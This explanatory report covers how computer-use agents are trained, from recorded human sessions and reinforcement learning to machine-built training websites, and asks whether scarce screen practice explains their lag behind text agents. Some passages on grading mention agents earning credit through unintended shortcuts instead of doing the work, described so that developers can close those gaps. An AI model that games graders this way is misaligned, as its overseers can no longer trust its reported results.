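Developers start with a model that can already process text and images, and usually train it first by imitation. The model learns to predict what a person did next in a recorded session, given an instruction and some screenshots from that session.

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes how to make such recordings. Its software runs in the background on people's own computers and saves screen video, mouse and keyboard input, and accessibility trees. One task can produce thousands of tiny events, so the software merges key presses into text and reduces each mouse movement to its start and end. It then pairs each click with a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because in a later one the pointer might already be on the right button and show where to click.

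A recording of someone using a computer shows what they did but not why. ByteDance's team first asked people to add their reasoning afterwards, but they could hardly ever reconstruct it, so the team had them think aloud as they worked. It recruited experts for complex tasks and novices for unfamiliar ones, because novices show how to explore a program and recover from mistakes. Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the reasoning instead, and used it to find steps where the person had made an error.

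An agent trained by imitation may make a mistake that takes it to a screen not in any recording, where it has no example of how to recover. This problem matters more in long tasks. ByteDance therefore also had people supervise the model live. At each step the model suggested an action, and the person accepted it or substituted a better one.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task on a simulated computer, a grader scores the result, and training makes the actions from better-than-expected attempts more likely. This works best if the model already succeeds occasionally. One of the smaller OpenCUA models completed 18.4% of OSWorld tasks on a single attempt, but 39.2% at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning can turn some of those occasional successes into regular ones.

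Long tasks are harder to learn from. If an agent has a 1% chance of completing a task and tries it eight times, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time. When the grader records only passes and failures, the model then has no better attempt to learn from. Partial credit helps because it can distinguish between failed attempts. *InfiniteWeb* (2026), which trained agents on generated websites, found that rewarding intermediate progress gave the agents 4.4 times as many tasks they could learn from.

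### What one environment needs

A training environment needs software, a starting state, a task, a grader and a way to reset everything. Alibaba's *Qwen-CUA* (2026) adds good demonstrations of behaviour that a model is unlikely to discover by trial and error. OSWorld 2.0, a test rather than a training set, needs the same five parts, and its construction shows why each is expensive.

Software is the most obvious expense, since XLANG Lab had to build and host its own websites. It renamed most of those modelled on real ones, calling the email service MailHub, for example, so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't then open the real Gmail.

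An environment's starting state can take as much work to build as its software, because every receipt, email and account record has to agree with the rest. Companies seldom publish records like these because they contain private data. Most public material consists of introductory tutorials or isolated questions, neither of which covers a complete piece of work.

XLANG Lab tried several ways of finding tasks. Interviews with professionals produced good ideas but took too much time to use widely. Questionnaires were quick, but respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions. In the end, the lab relied mainly on its own trained annotators.

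A language model could propose tasks much faster, but *OSWorld 2.0* lists three recurring problems with its proposals. The input files were unrealistic. The workflows tended to string together unrelated operations, which makes a task longer without making any step depend on an earlier one. The proposals also did not account for other ways of solving the task, which could let an agent earn credit without doing the work. The lab kept using the model for ideas but had people design the tasks.

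Grading has similar problems. If the user wants the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route will pass. Graders can also be too strict, as some were in the original OSWorld. To catch both kinds of error, a coding agent wrote a first set of tests for each task, two people completed the task independently, and several AI agents attempted it. The median task takes 1.6 hours, so the two human attempts alone take more than three hours for a task of that length.

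Resetting is easy for one computer but harder for thousands. Each of XLANG Lab's websites can load a saved state and keeps separate data for every visitor, so agents don't alter one another's mailboxes. ByteDance ran several thousand virtual machines at once. Its agent took an average of four seconds per step, so a 50-step attempt lasted more than three minutes and may have produced only a single pass or fail result.

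Building a task with a grader takes about 50 times as much human work as recording a task, based on figures from two projects. Wang and colleagues' annotators recorded about one task every six minutes, while the original OSWorld took nearly five hours of work per task, although that includes building the platform.

### What more recordings did

Wang and colleagues collected 22,625 recordings, averaging 18.6 steps, from more than 140 programs and 190 websites on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. The work took six months and cost about $32,000, including the written reasoning. That is about $1.40 per recording, so price can't have kept large companies from collecting similar ones.

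With these and other recordings, the team trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had scored 5.0% on OSWorld-Verified. The resulting model, OpenCUA-72B, scored 45.0%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4. With METR's formula and usual slope, its horizon grew from about 5 seconds to about two minutes, a factor of 24. (At a slope of 1, the factor is about 7.)

That is a very large gain for a model that was already good at text and images. The training data also included general text and images, grounding data, and 8,000 attempts in which OpenAI's o3 planned and the Jedi model clicked, so the gain didn't come from recordings alone. Some of the original model's failures may also have come from an unfamiliar action format, and learning a format is a shallow improvement.

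Most of the gain comes from something other than better clicking. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-32B and the much smaller OpenCUA-Qwen2-7B were about equally good at locating screen elements on OSWorld-G, scoring 46.5% and 45.7%. But on OSWorld-Verified, the untrained model completed 3.9% of tasks and the smaller trained model 23.1%. Training must have taught the smaller model other skills, such as knowing which menu to open, when to check the result and when to stop.

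Wang and colleagues also trained the small model on different numbers of recordings. It scored 9.8% on OSWorld with 7,000 recordings from Ubuntu, and 18.5% with 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS. Most of the additional recordings came from other operating systems, so at least some of what the model learned from them carried over to OSWorld.

Scores were still rising at the largest amounts of data tested. Going from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu recordings raised the average score on three benchmarks by 72%, and going from 3,000 to 14,000 Windows and macOS recordings raised it by 125%. Each doubling of the data therefore raised the average by around 40%. Growth at that rate can't continue for long, since a score can't exceed 100%, but these models were still far below that limit.

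Models did best on the operating system they had trained on. Ubuntu recordings helped more on OSWorld, while recordings from other systems helped more on two tests that use Windows or macOS. The difference was smaller on the Windows test that shares some programs with OSWorld, which suggests that knowing a program helps even when its windows look different.

A developer with plenty of recordings in 2024 could still have trained a poor agent, because the training method also mattered. When the team trained a model on about 27,000 recordings without the detailed reasoning and the rest of its method, the model scored 4.4%. The full method raised the score to 18.5% with about the same number of recordings, whereas almost quadrupling the number of recordings had only doubled the score.

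### What practice did

UI-TARS-2 shows the effect of reinforcement learning more clearly because ByteDance reported scores from immediately before and after it. Most of the relevant training took place in a browser. In some tasks, the agent had to answer obscure questions by following links, and in others it had to use the functions of 690 websites.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
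| OSWorld (desktop) | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 64.6% | 73.3% |

The gains on desktops and phones are the most interesting because the agent had practised mainly on websites, so it evidently learned something more general than the layout of particular pages. But the desktop gain was small. In METR's terms, the horizon grew by 23%, or less than a third of a doubling, compared with a gap of 40 to 100 times.

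On the general website tasks, the agent also needed fewer steps as training progressed, while its rewards rose. Training can therefore reduce at least some of the unnecessary steps that agents take.

Many of ByteDance's tasks had no exact grader, so UI-TARS-2 itself judged whether attempts at them had succeeded, using the text history and the last five screenshots. On 300 human-labelled attempts, its judgments were reasonably accurate, but it passed a fairly high share of the failed attempts. Training succeeded anyway. ByteDance says this is because a failed attempt still contains many correct steps, so rewarding it by mistake does some good. *CUA-Gym*, however, argues that errors by AI judges make training unstable. If ByteDance is right, training tasks can be much rougher than test tasks, and machine-written ones may be good enough to learn from even though XLANG Lab rejected most of them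 for its benchmark.

ByteDance trained one agent only to click and a second agent both to click and to use tools such as a terminal. The second agent had half as much clicking practice but did better even on tasks that allowed only clicking. Practice with text tools can therefore make up for some missing screen practice, and a shortage of screen environments may have held agents back less than a count of those environments would suggest.

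### Websites built by machine

By 2026, coding models were good enough to build training environments. *CUA-Gym* has coding agents write each task's instruction, starting state and grader together and check that they are consistent. For *Weblica* (2026), Claude Code wrote 2,560 training websites, which came with 44,227 tasks. At OSWorld's rate of five hours per task, people would have needed more than 200,000 hours to create that many.

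Generated sites are also fast. Resetting one or getting a screenshot after an action takes 50 to 150 milliseconds, whereas OSWorld 2.0's harness pauses for three seconds after every action. Their main weakness, *Weblica* found, is that they drift toward a similar look and content unless varied categories and visual styles are specified.

Rebuilding real websites is one way around this. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebAnything*, have one AI agent explore a site and build a working copy, and a separate checker looks for faults and sends the copy back for repairs. They made 244 copies with 12,984 tasks.

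More environments seem to produce better agents. In *InfiniteWeb*, practice on generated websites raised scores from 23.0% to 28.7% on Online-Mind2Web, from 24.5% to 31.4% on OSWorld, and from 6.4% to 10.3% on a phone benchmark. As with UI-TARS-2, practice on websites helped on desktops and phones, and the gains grew with the amount of training data. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) found that scores on WebArena and Online-Mind2Web generally rose as it added practice sites, while agents trained on a fixed set of data hardly improved.

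A harder test is whether an agent improves on websites it has never seen. In *WebGym*, Bai and Taymanov (2026) trained an agent on a collection of nearly 300,000 tasks and tested it only on sites outside the training set, where it improved substantially. *RecreationWorld* (2026) also found early signs that training helps on benchmarks unlike the training tasks.

The table converts the OSWorld results into horizons with METR's usual slope of 0.6.

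| Change in training | Score before | Score after | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-72B, full training | 5.0% | 45.0% | 24 |
| Small OpenCUA model, 7,000 to 27,000 recordings | 9.8% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| *InfiniteWeb*, practice on generated websites | 24.5% | 31.4% | 1.5 |
| UI-TARS-2, mostly browser practice | 43.0% | 47.5% | 1.2 |

The model with the largest gain began with almost no skill at the task, while the one with the smallest gain had already learned from many demonstrations. No single result comes close to closing a 40- to 100-fold gap for a good agent. But developers can repeat and combine these methods, and ByteDance and Yutori both describe doing so in cycles.

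### Navigator n2

Yutori, a company that develops computer-use agents, reports in *Navigator n2* (2026) that it generated more than 10,000 tasks across hundreds of programs in about two months and used them to train a model with 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Computer-use agents helped make the tasks. They first explored each program to avoid tasks based on features it didn't have. Yutori then gave every task a grader and had agents attempt it, looking for bad work that passed, good work that failed, and unintended shortcuts to the right result. It fixed each problem by repairing the task, the grader or the simulated program. Once n2 had learned to complete a task reliably through reinforcement learning, Yutori moved the task into the imitation stage and replaced it with a harder one.

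Navigator n2's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was 65.2%. Claude models with partial scores of about 55% and 68% completed 21% and 31% of the workflows, respectively, so n2 probably completes between a quarter and a third. In Yutori's comparison, n2 scored slightly below Claude Fable 5 (66.1%) and above GPT-5.6 Sol (62.6%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (55.7%). n2 costs $1.46 per task, while Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in XLANG Lab's tests.

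If a small model with specialised practice can match much larger general ones, practice must matter a great deal. Size alone doesn't explain n2's 85.3% on OSWorld-Verified, since Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B is about as large and scored 65.9%.

But Yutori gives no score for the model before this training, so outsiders can't tell how much the 10,000 tasks added to what the starting model could already do. According to Yutori's *Introducing Navigator*, an earlier model in the series, n1, began as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which could already use a computer to some extent. OpenCUA's table lists a Qwen3-VL model at 38.1% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 5.0% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Switching from the older model to the newer one would have gained a developer 33 points before any training of its own.

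### Other explanations for the gains

Scores have risen since 2025, and the best screenshot-only score on OSWorld-Verified nearly doubled in about a year while developers were building large numbers of environments. It is difficult to tell how much the environments contributed, because models also became better at reasoning, reading images and writing code over the same period. UI-TARS-2, for example, started from a model with extensive reasoning training, and ByteDance noticed that general reinforcement learning carried over to its agent tasks.

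If an agent can run code as well as use the screen, a rising score may partly reflect less use of the screen. Yutori trained Navigator n2 to choose between using the mouse, using a command line and writing scripts. UI-TARS-2 scored 7.0% on a set of difficult English research questions with only the screen, and 29.6% when it also had tools.

Some training material also closely resembles the tests. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers more than 30,000 gradable tasks, including some in lightweight copies of OSWorld's desktop. *Weblica* based its list of skills on common websites and on benchmarks such as Online-Mind2Web. Both approaches are legitimate, but an agent trained extensively on a replica of OSWorld's desktop may do less well in an unfamiliar accounting program. Wang and colleagues excluded OSWorld's tasks from their recordings to avoid the most direct problem, training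 on the test tasks themselves.

Differences in training may explain why scores on the OS-Omni benchmark vary so widely between operating systems. Gemini 4 Argon completed nearly all of the benchmark's Linux tasks but fewer than a fifth of its iPhone tasks, which take people about as long. The high Linux score suggests that screens are not inherently hard for AI. Developers have trained heavily on Linux desktops, which are free to copy and run in large numbers. The phone tasks may also have been harder for other reasons, such as unfamiliar gestures or the lack of a terminal.

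Text agents also improved, which is a further problem for the scarcity explanation. If a lack of screen practice had caused most of the gap, and developers then supplied that practice, screen agents should have gained on text agents. They have nearly caught up on short office tasks. On workflows of an hour or more, however, text agents' horizons were still roughly 30 to 70 times as long in late 2026, a ratio not clearly smaller than in 2025.

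The shortage of training tasks may have moved from short tasks to long ones. A coding model can produce thousands of small websites, but people still need days to design and check a task such as filing an expense claim across a mailbox, a bank and two company systems. Long tasks also produce fewer successes to learn from. Navigator n2, whose training emphasised workflows of hundreds of steps, did well on OSWorld 2.0, as would be expected if a lack of long training tasks were holding agents back. Yutori's system for generating tasks suggests that the shortage may not last.

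### Telling scarcity from difficulty

A decisive experiment would give two copies of one model equal practice on the same tasks, with the same graders. One copy would use only windows and menus, and the other only commands that can do the same things. Researchers would repeat the training with, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tasks, then test both copies on unfamiliar programs, with tasks ranging from two minutes to several hours.

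If scarce training caused the gap, the two copies should do about equally well after equal practice. If screens are inherently harder, the copy that uses windows should stay behind however much both practice, or need far more practice to catch up. The long tasks matter most, because a small disadvantage per step could go unnoticed in a two-minute task but add up to failure in a two-hour one.

The studies of 2025 and 2026 each supply part of this. OpenCUA varied the number of recordings and *WebGym* used unfamiliar sites, but neither had a text agent for comparison. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* found little difference between screens and commands that offered the same operations, but it didn't give the models equal practice with each. If those models had practised less on screens, as most had, then a large inherent disadvantage for screens is unlikely on tasks of that kind.
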